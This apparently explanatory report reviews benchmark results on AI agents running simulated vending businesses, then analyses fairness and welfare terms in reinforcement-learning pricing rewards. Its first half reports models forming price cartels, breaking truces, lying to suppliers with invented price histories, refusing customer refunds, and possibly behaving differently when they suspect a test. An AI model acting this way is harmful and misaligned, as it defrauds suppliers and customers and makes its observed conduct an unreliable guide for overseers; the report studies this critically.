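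When Opus 4.8 turned down a shady proposal, it seemed to do so to avoid a penalty. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had given moral reasons. A model that stays honest to avoid a penalty is likely to behave worse when it expects nobody to check, and an automatic reply from management is a fairly strong sign that nobody will.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 followed in June. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena runs in which the new model competed with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Only Fable 5 proposed price-fixing, yet it finished last. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, while GPT-5.5 never did.

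Five runs are few, so Andon Labs ran 24 more in other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of its 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. This suggests that Fable 5 is more prone to form cartels, but if the two models were equally prone, a gap at least this wide would occur about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude, but the share of emails in which it tried to coordinate was more than double Opus 4.8's.

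In one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". It also planned to make a struggling competitor depend on it for stock and then dictate that competitor's prices. This could be worse for buyers than a cartel, because the competitor would have no good way to undercut the dictated prices.

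### The $2.15 price floor

In July, Claude Opus 5 played six Arena games against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. (Some press accounts credit Opus 5 with a record $11,182 in this contest, but that is its average when running alone.)

In the best-known episode, all three sellers were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol emailed the others to propose that nobody sell for less than $2.15. After they agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, according to TechCrunch's report, which Reece (2026) quotes.

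Sellers are tempted to break a price agreement because Arena customers almost always choose the cheapest seller. Suppose 90 customers want a drink and each bottle costs the seller $1.50. If three sellers charge $2.15 and split the market, each sells 30 bottles and makes a profit of $19.50. If one seller charges $2.14 while the others keep to the agreement, it sells all 90 bottles and makes $57.60.

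Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. According to *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of the TechCrunch story, Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation but declined to report it, then matched the $2.14 price. Sol, which had broken the agreement first, asked management to fine or disqualify Opus 5.

The quarrel had so far saved customers one cent a bottle, and both sellers were still charging about 43 percent more than the drinks had cost them. But buyers usually benefit when sellers break promises to each other, and Opus 5 broke eleven truces over the six games, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3. Breaking them may have undone some of the harm its cartels did to customers.

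TechRepublic also reports that Opus 5 recognised at one point that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, but later proposed price floors or a division of products. Two Q-learning agents that collude leave no such written proposal for a court to use as evidence. Cartels that agents arrange by email are therefore easier to prosecute, as long as investigators read the emails.

### Fewer cartels, more lies to suppliers

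Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports the September results, in which new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI played four Arena games against one another and none colluded. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, whereas Opus 5 had proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its games. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games and finished with $10,530 on average, about $2,400 more than either rival.

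All three lied to suppliers. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. Opus 5.5, for example, was paying $1.35 for a soda when it told another supplier that it paid $1.00, a discount it had requested but failed to get. The new supplier matched the $1.00 price. In another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its price history.

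These lies cost suppliers money, and customers may gain if cheaper stock leads to cheaper drinks. But other conduct hurt customers. Opus 5.5 refused refunds, Grok 4.7 refused most refunds, and GPT-6 Sol sold stock it had promised to withdraw.

High earnings don't require any of this. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which Andon Labs says never lied, leads the solo ranking with an average of $15,515, followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428.

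### What Opus 5 gained by refusing refunds

Refusing a refund for a faulty item is a simple form of exploitation, because the customer has paid for something that doesn't work and has no other way to get the money back.

Over the six July games, Opus 5 paid its customers $8.54 in total. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655, about 77 times as much, and still won. Any difference in the number of complaints they received can't explain much of this gap, because both sold at the same spot and earned similar amounts.

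In one run, Opus 5 concluded that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), with no clear penalty. Agents pay $100 per million output tokens, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, so a reply of 1,000 tokens, including the thinking behind it, costs 10 cents. Several hundred such replies would cost tens of dollars on top of the refunds.

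Judged by the score alone, Opus 5 was right and Sol wasted about $109 a game, or 1.5 percent of its final balance. The score leaves out customers, so this is an incomplete reward rather than reward hacking.

Opus 5 gained little by paying customers less than Sol did. If it had paid them as much, it would have finished with about $6,900, still in second place and far ahead of Kimi K3. Supplier prices, stocking and competition for the cheapest drink decided the result.

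| Model | Average balance when running alone | Price agreements with rivals | Refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Yes | Paid none |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Some at first, none in later games | Paid all |
| Opus 5 | $11,182 | In all six Arena games | Paid $8.54 in six Arena games |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Yes | Paid $655 in the same games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | None | Refused most |
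| Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | None | Refused them |

Three of the four models that refused refunds earned more than GPT-5.6 Sol when run alone, but their higher earnings should not be attributed to the refusals. Opus 5 earned $1,563 more than Sol, about 14 times what matching Sol's refunds in an Arena game would have cost. Results also vary so much between runs that this lead may be luck.

The score therefore explains why refusing is tempting, but it can't explain why one model gave in and another didn't. Both had the same instructions and stood to gain from the same refusals. The difference has to come from the models, and so from how their developers trained them. Cartels point the same way. Anthropic's models went from colluding in every game to colluding in none within about two months, while the scoring stayed the same. (Opus 5.5 also faced rivals that didn't want to collude, though that doesn't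 explain its own thirty rejections.)

GPT-5.6 Sol kept paying despite an instruction to maximise its balance. An agent that learned by trial and error from the same score would probably end up refusing. If a seller fine-tuned GPT-5.6 Sol on its final balance, $109 a game would be a small but steady incentive to refuse, and it is unclear how long the habit of paying would last.

### The models knew it was a simulation

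One defence of Opus 5 is that nobody lost any money. When people bluff at poker or bankrupt their opponents at Monopoly, we don't conclude that they would cheat a customer. The models often suspected that the vending business wasn't real. Sky News' *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) quotes the philosopher Henry Shevlin, who thinks current models have a good grasp of their situation, including when they are being tested. Fable 5 used the simulation as an excuse for keeping a refund, reasoning that "customers are part of the simulation anyway".

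The defence is a good reason not to treat 9 cartels in 12 runs as a forecast for real shops. A model that expects no real penalty may also collude more than it would where executives can go to prison.

But awareness of being in a simulation can't explain everything. Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud in a simulation even when the testers tried to get it to, although the insurer was just as simulated as the customers. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily someone could detect the misconduct rather than how much harm it would do. A model that suspects a test might also behave better if it expects the testers to disapprove of misconduct. That could partly explain GPT-5.5's perfect record on refunds, so models might behave better or worse in real businesses than in simulations.

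It also matters whether a model can tell a simulation from reality. Someone playing Monopoly knows for certain that it is a game. In Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, a co-founder of Andon Labs says it is less clear that models can make this distinction reliably enough for it to restrain them. A real customer's refund request reaches the model as a short piece of text, much like a simulated one. A model that mistakes the customer for part of a test could refuse to refund a real person's $2.50.

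Shevlin thinks such scheming is less likely in public models, because developers put them through final rounds of training to reinforce good behaviour. That is only mildly reassuring, since Opus 4.6 was also a public model. A more direct test would be to give the same model two versions of the job, one with strong evidence that the shop is real, and compare what it pays out in each.

### The real shop that gave its stock away

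Anthropic and Andon Labs had already tried a real shop, with almost the opposite result. In Project Vend, a Claude model nicknamed Claudius ran a small vending business in Anthropic's San Francisco office for a month in 2025 (VendingMarketWatch's *Can AI run a successful vending business* (2025)). Its instructions were again to "generate profits", this time by stocking popular products, and included a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Its tools included notes, web search and access to the office's chat system to talk to customers (Willison's *Project Vend*).

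Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that Claudius, the AI agent running the shop, lost money over time, partly because customers talked it into selling at a heavy loss. These sales hurt the shop's owner rather than its customers.

Anthropic thought the model had probably lacked the right tools, and for a second phase it added better ones and another AI agent as chief executive. A similar pair of agents then ran a kiosk for the Wall Street Journal in December 2025. The sales agent received $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Reporters persuaded it to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

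The models' generosity in the office shop and ruthlessness in simulations probably have more to do with the age of the models than with whether the customers were real. The office shop began with Claude Sonnet 3.7, a much older model than those that formed cartels, and the older Sonnet 4.5 turned down collusion on moral grounds even in simulation. The two set-ups also give customers different amounts of power. Anthropic's staff could argue with Claudius for as long as they liked, and a model trained to be helpful has trouble refusing a discount to someone who argues for one. Vending-Bench customers send emails, which the agent can ignore.

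Nobody has yet published a good test of the newest models with real customers and real refund requests. Andon Labs has opened a shop in San Francisco, but Slashdot reported in September that it had few customers and was losing money fast. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a newer benchmark, models invent their own businesses and compete for real profit. One business, which prints funeral programmes on the day of the order, had lost $503 after two sales. Others had sold nothing, so there are very few customers whose treatment could be studied.

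## Fairness terms in the reward

The obvious remedy for a reward that leaves out customers is to add a term for them. *Reinforcement Learning for Fair Dynamic Pricing* (Maestre, Duque and colleagues, 2018), by researchers at the Spanish bank BBVA, adds a fairness term to a pricing agent's reward and defines a policy as fair if different groups of customers get similar prices. The agent narrowed the price gaps, mostly by charging less to the people who had been paying most. But the measure gives equal high prices the same perfect score as equal low ones, and other reasonable definitions of a fair price would push prices in the opposite direction.

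The motive behind BBVA AI Factory's *Adding fairness to dynamic pricing with Reinforcement Learning* (2018) was partly commercial. The paper presents its method as a way to win the trust of returning customers.

### Four groups of simulated customers

Each simulated customer belongs to one of four groups and accepts a price a with probability

φ(a) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + wa))

This is the same curve as in the ZipRecruiter study, with b for how keen the group is and w for how it reacts to price. Prices go up to about 10.

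| Group | Accept a price of 2 | Accept 6 | Accept 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 100% | 98% | under 1% |
| 2 | 90% | 8% | under 1% |
| 3 | 40% | 72% | 91% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Group 3 judges quality by price, and group 4 ignores the price. Real customers like these would be easy to exploit because they lack information or aren't paying attention.

The agent observes which group the customer belongs to and how fair its prices have been so far. After each offer it receives

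r = β_p exp(−(p − p_t)² / σ_p) + β_f exp(−(f − f_t)² / σ_f)

Here p is the price, scaled between 0 and 1, or −0.5 if the customer refuses, and f is the fairness score. p_t and f_t are targets, the two β's are weights, and the two σ's set how quickly the reward falls as the agent moves away from a target.

This formula does not include profit. The first term rewards the agent for getting close to a target price, which was the highest possible price in every experiment that used the term. If σ_p is 1, a sale at the top price earns a reward of 1, a sale at half that price earns 0.78, and a refusal earns 0.11. Halving the price halves the seller's revenue but lowers the agent's reward by only 22 percent, so the agent will cut prices too far to avoid refusals. This fits the results, in which the agent charged group 1 an average of 5.8 and group 2 an average of 2.0, although revenue peaks at about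 6.6 for group 1 and 3.1 for group 2. The reward also leaves out costs, so it gave the agent no signal that a sale was below cost.

The fairness term has the same shape, so an agent loses reward for being fairer than the target, for example by reaching 0.90 when the target is 0.75. A floor enforced with a multiplier, like the one on insurance renewals, wouldn't penalize the extra fairness.

Maestre and colleagues ran five experiments. Revenue here is relative to the first.

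| What the reward counts | Group 1 price | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Fairness score | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price only | 5.8 | 2.0 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 0.62 | 100 |
| Price and fairness, target 0.75 | 5.5 | 2.1 | 8.5 | 6.6 | 0.76 | 91 |
| Price and fairness, target 0.90 | 5.6 | 2.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 0.88 | 82 |
| Fairness only | 2.7 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 0.99 | 40 |
| Nothing (random prices) | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 0.97 | 47 |

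With a target of 0.90, groups 3 and 4, the customers who were easiest to exploit, paid about 30 percent less than they did without the fairness term. The other two groups paid about the same as before. Most of group 2 would have refused a higher price, so the agent did better to narrow the gap by lowering prices for groups 3 and 4. The seller's revenue fell by 18 percent.

With the looser target, the agent cut group 4's price to 6.6 and left group 3 at 8.5. Group 4 therefore did slightly better under the looser target than under the stricter one. The score depends on how uneven the prices are, not on which group gets a price cut.

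The last row is the most worrying. Random prices scored 0.97 because the score compares group averages, and random prices have nearly the same average in every group. Yet one member of a group might pay several times as much as another.

BBVA's agent also had no competitors, as *Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets* (2025) points out, so only refusals held its prices down.

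### What Jain's index measures

The fairness score is a version of *Jain's index*, which Jain and two co-authors proposed in 1984 to measure how evenly a shared computer system divides its resources. If n users receive amounts x₁ to xₙ, the index is

J = (x₁ + … + xₙ)² / [n (x₁² + … + xₙ²)]

It equals 1 if everyone receives the same amount and 1/n if one of n users gets everything, so with two users it runs from 0.5 to 1.

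Maestre and colleagues replaced the users with groups of customers and the amounts with average prices. Because a higher price is bad for a customer, whereas more of a resource is good for a user, they "rotated" the index by replacing each average price with its distance below the maximum price. Suppose there are two groups and the maximum price is 60.

| Average prices | Original index | Rotated index |
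|---|---|---|
| 5 and 15 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 45 and 55 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 10 and 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 59 and 59 | 1 | 1 |

The rotation makes a gap of 10 count for less when prices are low. This may be why the agent rewarded only for fairness ended up charging about 2.7, since its random trials lowered the score less at low prices. But once prices are equal, their level doesn't affect the score, because both versions measure the gaps between groups and not how much anyone pays.

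An agent that is also rewarded for profit can close a price gap by raising the lower price. For the insurer that charged shoppers 500 and inert customers 600, charging everybody 600 would reduce profit by 1,000, while charging everybody 500 would reduce it by 9,100. If the insurer added a fairness term just strong enough to close the gap, the shoppers would pay 100 more and the inert customers would gain nothing.

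The rotated index also depends on a maximum price that the seller chooses. Prices of 5 and 55 score 0.59 if the maximum is 60. If the seller raises the maximum to 600 and never charges anything close to it, the same prices score 0.998.

BBVA AI Factory wrongly describes the two-group index as the percentage of people for whom the policy is fair, and quotes Maestre's hope of conveying the measure to customers. The index ignores how many people are in each group, so a score of 0.80 for prices of 5 and 15 doesn't mean that four in five people got a fair deal. By that description, a bank that charged everybody 59 could tell its customers that its prices were 100 percent fair.

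### Four definitions of a fair price

Similar prices are only one idea of fairness. Cohen, Elmachtoub and Lei (2022), in *Price Discrimination with Fairness Constraints*, compare four, each of which a seller can satisfy fully or in part:

- *Price fairness*: both groups get the same price.
- *Demand fairness*: the same share of each group buys.
- *Surplus fairness*: the average member of each group gets the same surplus, counting people who don't buy as zero.
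- *No-purchase valuation fairness*: the people who don't buy value the product equally, on average, in both groups.

The last is the least familiar. It is meant to capture how badly the people who were priced out wanted the product.

Suppose the shop from the first section has 60 students, whose valuations are spread evenly from 0 to 60, and 100 other customers, whose valuations are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each unit still costs 20. The table gives the most profitable prices under each definition.

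| Requirement | Student price | Other price | Profit | Students' surplus | Others' surplus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 2,000 | 200 | 800 | 3,000 |
| Price fairness | 50 | 50 | 1,800 | 50 | 1,250 | 3,100 |
| Demand fairness | 37 | 62 | 1,988 | 263 | 731 | 2,982 |
| Surplus fairness | 33 | 65 | 1,925 | 361 | 601 | 2,887 |
| No-purchase valuation fairness | 50 | 50 | 1,800 | 50 | 1,250 | 3,100 |

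Price fairness raises the student price and demand fairness lowers it, so the shop can't have both. At a price of 50, half of the other customers buy but only a sixth of the students do. *Robust Dynamic Pricing and Admission Control with Fairness Guarantees* (2026) likewise points out that charging everyone the same for a service can still leave some groups with much less access.

Cohen and colleagues prove that no price can satisfy all four definitions unless the two groups value the product equally on average. This is because a group's average valuation can be calculated from the price it faces, the share who buy, the average surplus and the average valuation of those who don't buy. If all four match between the groups, the average valuations must match too. When valuations are spread evenly from zero, as in the shop, only price fairness and no-purchase valuation fairness can hold together.

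Price fairness gives the higher sum of profit and consumer surplus here, but it is hard to call fair to the students, who lose three quarters of their surplus. Demand fairness is better for them and costs the seller almost nothing. Cohen and colleagues suggest it for education and healthcare, where access matters most. They prove that demand fairness always lowers the sum if demand is linear, though in the shop the loss is less than 1 percent.

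### When equal prices shut people out

Price fairness can also backfire. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, a product costs 0.60 to supply, and 35 percent of customers value it at 0 to 1 and the rest at 0 to 4.50. Without a fairness requirement, the seller charges the first group 0.80 and the second 2.55.

If a regulator requires the seller to shrink this gap, at first the low price rises, the high price falls, and the sum of profit and surplus goes up. When the gap has shrunk by about a fifth, the prices are roughly 0.91 and 2.29, and the first group brings in too little profit to justify a further cut in the second group's price. If the regulator requires a smaller gap than that, the seller charges everyone 2.55. The first group then buys nothing, the second pays its original price, and the seller earns less than it did with no rule.

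This happens when the low-value group is small or values the product much less than the other group. An agent with a strong fairness term could learn to do the same, and it would score perfectly on Jain's index because it offers both groups the same price, even though one group never accepts it.

A partial requirement is safer and gets most of the benefit. In the shop with students, halving the gap leads to prices of 45 and 55. The sum rises by 75, three quarters of the gain from full price fairness, and the shop loses 50 in profit instead of 200. Cohen and colleagues find more generally that the first small increase in price fairness reduces the seller's profit the least and brings the most benefit.

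### Prices that are fair on average

A seller can satisfy some pairs of fairness requirements by setting prices partly at random. *Doubly Fair Dynamic Pricing* (Xu, Qiao and Wang, 2022) requires the average price offered to be the same for two groups, and also the average price paid by those who accept. The first doesn't guarantee the second, because men and women could be offered the same price on average while the women who buy pay more on average than the men who buy.

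A single fixed price meets both requirements, but it usually isn't the most profitable option. In the paper's example, group 1 makes up 30 percent of customers and group 2 the rest, and the seller can charge 0.625, 0.70 or 1.

| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Revenue per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single price | 1 | 1 | 0.500 |
| Best doubly fair policy | 0.625 for 20 in 29, 1 for the rest | 0.70 for 25 in 29, 1 for the rest | 0.510 |
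| No fairness requirement | 1 | 0.70 | 0.542 |

Under the doubly fair policy, both groups get an average offer of about 0.74, and the buyers in both pay about 0.73. Compared with the best single price, nobody pays more and the seller earns 2 percent more. Compared with having no fairness requirement, the seller loses about 6 percent of its revenue, group 1 gains, and the unlucky members of group 2 lose.

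The guarantee covers groups, not individuals. Two people in group 1 with identical circumstances can get prices of 0.625 and 1 purely by chance. Xu and colleagues suggest that a shop could vary prices this way through random discounts or coupons. Customers tolerate those, but they may be less tolerant if they learn that the randomness is there to balance average prices between groups.

Xu and colleagues also designed an algorithm, closer to a bandit than to full reinforcement learning, that starts with no information about demand and learns the best doubly fair policy. The average offers are equal from the start, but the average prices paid become equal only as the algorithm learns. Its total loss of revenue, measured against the best doubly fair policy, grows roughly with the square root of the number of customers. This excludes the revenue lost by being doubly fair. In the example, that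 loss is 0.032 per customer, or about 317 after 10,000 customers, while the square root of 10,000 is 100. So unless the constants are large, a seller with enough customers will lose more to the fairness requirement than to learning.

### Customers who refuse unequal prices

Perhaps the reward doesn't need a fairness term, because customers who dislike unequal prices will punish the seller anyway. Buchali (2021) tested this in *Price Discrimination with Inequity-Averse Consumers*, using a Q-learning agent whose reward was revenue alone. Two groups of simulated customers, modelled on BBVA's groups 1 and 2, became less likely to buy as the rotated Jain's index, a fairness measure, fell.

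| | Group 1 price | Group 2 price | Fairness index | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers don't mind unequal prices | 0.636 | 0.204 | 0.874 | 0.742 |
| Customers mind | 0.599 | 0.204 | 0.900 | 0.740 |

The agent learned to narrow the price gap entirely by charging group 1 less, but most of the effect comes from limiting its prices to steps of 0.1. When customers don't mind unequal prices, group 1 brings in 0.589 at a price of 0.6 and 0.587 at 0.7, so some runs settled on 0.6 and others on 0.7. A slight dislike of inequality moved nearly all of them to 0.6. When Buchali calculated the exact best prices without steps, group 1's price fell only from 0.656 to 0.649, or about 1 percent.

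So an agent rewarded with revenue will price fairly only to the extent that customers' dislike of unfairness reduces its revenue. At the prices the agent chose, that dislike cut group 1's chance of buying by only about 0.2 percentage points.

Stronger feelings about fairness would have a larger effect on prices, but they can leave some customers worse off. *Consumer Fairness Concerns and Price Discrimination of Two-Sided Platforms* (Su and Li, 2026) models customers who resent paying more than others do. Suppose the shop's other customers mind each unit of the gap between their price and the student price as much as a half-unit increase in their own price. The most profitable prices are then about 51 for them and 48 for students, instead of 60 and 40. The gap nearly disappears, but the students' surplus falls from 200 to 74. A student discount now drives away other customers, so the shop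 offers a smaller one.

Su and Li focus mainly on platforms that charge both buyers and sellers. A platform that loses a buyer also loses the seller's fee, so it has more reason not to offend buyers. If the shop earned an extra 10 from a supplier on every sale, the gap would shrink again, from 3.5 to 1.7. Without the resentment, the gap would be 20 with or without the supplier's payment. Su and Li think this may explain why Takeaway.com charges its customers the same service fee while Uber Eats price-discriminates, since restaurants on Uber Eats have other ways to reach customers. These examples are consistent with the theory but aren't a test of it.

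Customers can only resent a price difference they know about. *Price fairness and strategic obfuscation* (2021) finds that hiding other people's prices makes customers less concerned about these differences and gives sellers more power to raise prices, although customers then worry more about how the gains are split between them and the seller. A seller whose agent faces resentful customers can therefore either narrow the price gaps or make prices harder to compare, and the second is probably cheaper. This is a good argument for even weak disclosure rules.

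Chen, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Pricing in Social Networks with Individual and Group Fairness Considerations*, trained a neural network, without reinforcement learning, to price a product for users of Pokec, a Slovak social network. The friendships were real, but the demand was simulated. Customers bought less if their price was above their friends' average and more if it was below. The training objective was profit minus a penalty for any gap between the average prices for men and women. A second network was trained to predict each customer's gender from the first network's internal data, and the first was trained to make this difficult.

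In one test, profit per customer was 5.90 with a single price, 10.21 with personalised prices that ignored friendships, and 11.94 when the network took friendships into account. The gender gap was 0.43, within the limit of 0.5. The average customer's price was also 8.5 below their friends' average, which Chen and colleagues count as making the prices seem fairer.

The average person can get a better price than their friends only if popular people get higher prices. Someone with many friends counts in many people's comparisons, so one high price makes many other prices look like bargains. In this model, a network that maximises profit can increase profit by quoting popular customers prices they will probably refuse, because those few very bad offers make prices seem fairer to everyone else.

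Competition between sellers may also produce fairness, but the evidence offered for it can mislead. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing* rewards three competing sellers with profit and afterwards uses Jain's index to measure how evenly profits are spread among them. Two methods that train the sellers jointly score 0.94 and 0.96, and one that trains them separately scores 0.78. Sellers that colluded perfectly and split the proceeds equally would score 1, so these scores don't show whether customers were treated fairly.

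### Where to put the requirement

Pricing software often estimates how each group responds to price, then picks the most profitable prices. Elmachtoub, Kim and Tan (2026) ask in *Learning Fair Demand Models* which of these steps should include a fairness requirement.

Requiring estimates to be equally accurate for every group is common in machine learning but a poor idea for pricing. To meet the requirement, the seller has to make its estimate of price sensitivity worse for the group it understands better. It will charge that group less if it overstates the group's sensitivity and more if it understates it. Both errors meet the requirement equally well, so a rule meant to protect customers could cost them money. If the software picks between the two errors at random, enforcing the requirement slightly makes customers worse off on average.

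Requirements on prices or on demand work better, and whether to apply them in the estimates or when setting prices depends on which kind of fairness the seller wants. When the groups are of similar size and faced similar prices in the past, customers benefit more from price fairness if the seller builds it into the estimates, and more from demand fairness if the seller applies it when setting prices. Elmachtoub and colleagues also tested this on data about a tick-borne encephalitis vaccine, with customers grouped by income. Applying demand fairness when setting prices was better for both the seller and customers than building it into the estimates. For the other kinds of fairness, neither step was better for both.

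Another approach is to protect whichever group is worst off, for example by limiting the highest price, instead of making the groups equal. With this approach, the choice of step makes no difference. Such a limit can sometimes raise both profit and consumer surplus, but only if the seller had misjudged demand and was charging the wrong price.

An agent that learns as it sells loses additional revenue under a fairness limit. *Fairness-Aware Online Price Discrimination with Nonparametric Demand Models* studies a seller that makes few assumptions about demand and must always keep the price gap between groups within a limit. Even the best algorithm's revenue loss grows as the number of customers to the power of four fifths. Ignoring constants, the loss after 10,000 customers is about 1,600 customers' worth of revenue, compared with 100 for a seller whose loss grows as the square root of the number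 of customers. Experiments lose more revenue under the strict limit because the seller can't freely try a high price on one group and a low price on the other.

BBVA's agent faced no strict limit, since a reward only makes unfair prices less attractive. *Robust Dynamic Pricing and Admission Control with Fairness Guarantees* notes that most methods also enforce fairness through the objective or on average. Its own method requires fairness at every moment. Under this requirement, the most profitable price no longer always rises with demand, so a manager used to charging more on busy days might mistake a correct price for an error.

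Finally, customers may lie about which group they belong to. If students pay 40 and everyone else pays 60, a non-student can save 20 by using a student card. *Fairness-aware Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Strategic Buyers* (2025) describes a learning policy for sellers that can't check. The policy keeps prices close enough together that lying isn't worthwhile, and once buyers have learned that the prices are fair, its losses grow only with the square root of the time it runs. Price fairness therefore encourages honesty, which a seller would value even if it didn't care about fairness. Demand fairness increases the incentive to lie, because it widens the price gap in the shop from 20 to about 25.

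## Consumer welfare in the objective and in the rules

A fairness term compares customers with one another, so an agent can satisfy it and still overcharge all of them. A seller could instead add consumer surplus to the reward. In the shop example, a small weight on surplus helps buyers a lot and takes almost nothing from the seller's profit. The same weight does very little for customers who would stay at any price, and they are the easiest to exploit. Protecting them requires something else, such as a tax, a platform's rules or a regulator.

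### A weight on what buyers keep

The *welfare weight*, w, sets how much one unit of consumer surplus counts next to one unit of profit. In the shop, 100 − p people buy at price p and each unit costs 20, so the agent maximises

(p − 20)(100 − p) + w (100 − p)² / 2

The slope of this expression is 120 − 2p − w(100 − p), which reaches zero at

p = (120 − 100w) / (2 − w)

| w | Price | Profit | Change | Consumer surplus | Change |
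|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 1,600 | | 800 | |
| 0.1 | 57.9 | 1,596 | −0.3% | 886 | +11% |
| 0.25 | 54.3 | 1,567 | −2% | 1,045 | +31% |
| 0.5 | 46.7 | 1,422 | −11% | 1,422 | +78% |
| 1 | 20.0 | 0 | −100% | 3,200 | +300% |

The first price cuts cost the shop little because profit hardly changes near its peak. Cutting the price from 60 to 59 costs the shop 1 and gives buyers 40.5. Cutting it from 30 to 29 costs the shop 61 and gives buyers 70.5.

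When the weight w on consumer surplus is 1, the agent maximises the sum of profit and consumer surplus, and the price equals the unit cost. Above 1 it sells at a loss, and at 1.2 it gives the product away. *Optimal Auction Design for Dynamic Stochastic Environments* (2025) uses the same kind of objective for auctions, with a weight between 0 and 1, and notes that a higher weight requires a floor on the seller's revenue.

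A seller may still refuse to give up 0.3 percent. If rent and wages take 1,550 of the shop's 1,600, the 4 it loses at w = 0.1 is about 9 percent of what remains. The shop also gets nothing in return, because the profit term already includes any extra sales from the lower price, and a high discount factor already accounts for repeat business. Customers can't see the weight, so a manager who needs a better quarter can set it back to 0 without anyone noticing.

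### Customers who won't leave

A weight of 0.5 on consumer welfare is enough to cut the shop's price by more than a fifth, because buyers leave when the price rises, which already holds it down. The insurer's inert customers mostly renew at any price. Raising their premium from 500 to 600 adds 9,100 to profit and costs them between 9,300 and 9,500, depending on how much the two who leave valued the policy. The agent will therefore raise the premium unless w is at least about 0.96, so a weight of 0.5 does not prevent the increase.

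The same is true of a seller with enough data to charge each person what the product is worth to them. Each unit of surplus left to a buyer lowers this seller's profit by one unit and adds only the welfare weight w to the reward, so whenever w is below 1 the agent takes all the surplus. A welfare weight therefore works well against ordinary high prices but poorly against exploitation of inattention or personal data.

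### An electricity retailer that counts its customers' costs

In *A Dynamic pricing demand response algorithm for smart grid*, Lu, Hong and Zhang (2018) designed a Q-learning agent that sets retail prices for an electricity retailer, which buys power at a changing wholesale price. The agent's objective covers both the retailer's profit and its customers' costs. In simulations, the agent improved the retailer's profitability and reduced customers' energy costs. Both sides can gain if higher prices at expensive hours lead customers to use less power then, because the retailer and its customers can share the savings.

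Cao, Sun and Zhao (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Optimizing Dynamic Pricing algorithm in smart grid*, cite that work and use a similar design. Their reward for each customer and hour is

F = ρ (p − c) e − (1 − ρ)(p e + D)

Here p is the retail price, c the wholesale price and e the electricity used. D is the cost to the customer of using less than they wanted. The retailer chooses the weight ρ, which lies between 0 and 1.

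Cao and colleagues don't compare different weights, but the effect of ρ follows from the reward formula. The customer's bill, pe, has a weight of 2ρ − 1 in the reward, so a larger bill raises the reward when ρ is above one half and lowers it when ρ is below. At one half, the bill cancels out because the retailer receives whatever the customer pays, and the agent tries only to keep the wholesale cost and the discomfort low. If D measures the customer's loss correctly, the equivalent welfare weight is (1 − ρ)/ρ, so ρ = 0.9 corresponds to w = 0.11 and ρ = 0.5 to w = 1.

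In a simulation of three customers over one day, the customer who least minded cutting back paid the highest average price and cut back most. A real customer who knew this would have a reason to exaggerate how much they minded.

The discomfort term is essential because a low bill doesn't guarantee a high surplus. Suppose the shop's agent maximised profit minus w times what customers spend. This penalty, though meant to protect customers, would raise the price because people who don't buy spend nothing. As w goes from 0 to 0.5, the agent's best price, (60 − 50w)/(1 − w), would rise from 60 to 70, and consumer surplus would fall from 800 to 450.

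Later designs treat discomfort in different ways. *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Decision-Making Strategy Considering User Satisfaction Feedback in Demand Response* (Li and Lin, 2025) adds users' satisfaction to the reward through a penalty that adjusts over time. In *Capacity-constrained demand response in smart grids using deep reinforcement learning* (Abband Pashaki, Maleki and Badiee, 2026), the agent pays households to use less at busy hours, and each household weighs the payment against its dissatisfaction, appliance by appliance. In a simulation with data from three real households, the ratio of peak to average demand fell by about 23 percent.

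*Towards Affordable Energy* (Aguilar Escamilla, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes customers' bills in the reward but not the discomfort of using less electricity. The simulated utility charges a fixed 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, and each hour the agent decides how large a credit to offer customers for using less, up to 10 cents. The reward puts a weight of 0.3 on the utility's revenue (net of the wholesale cost) and 0.5 on customers' bills, with further terms for strain on the grid and the risk of extreme bills. Each dollar of credit paid therefore lowers the reward by 0.3 through revenue and raises it by 0.5 through bills. If those two weights were reversed, each dollar would lower the reward by 0.2 overall, and the agent would offer a credit only when its other effects on the reward made up for that loss.

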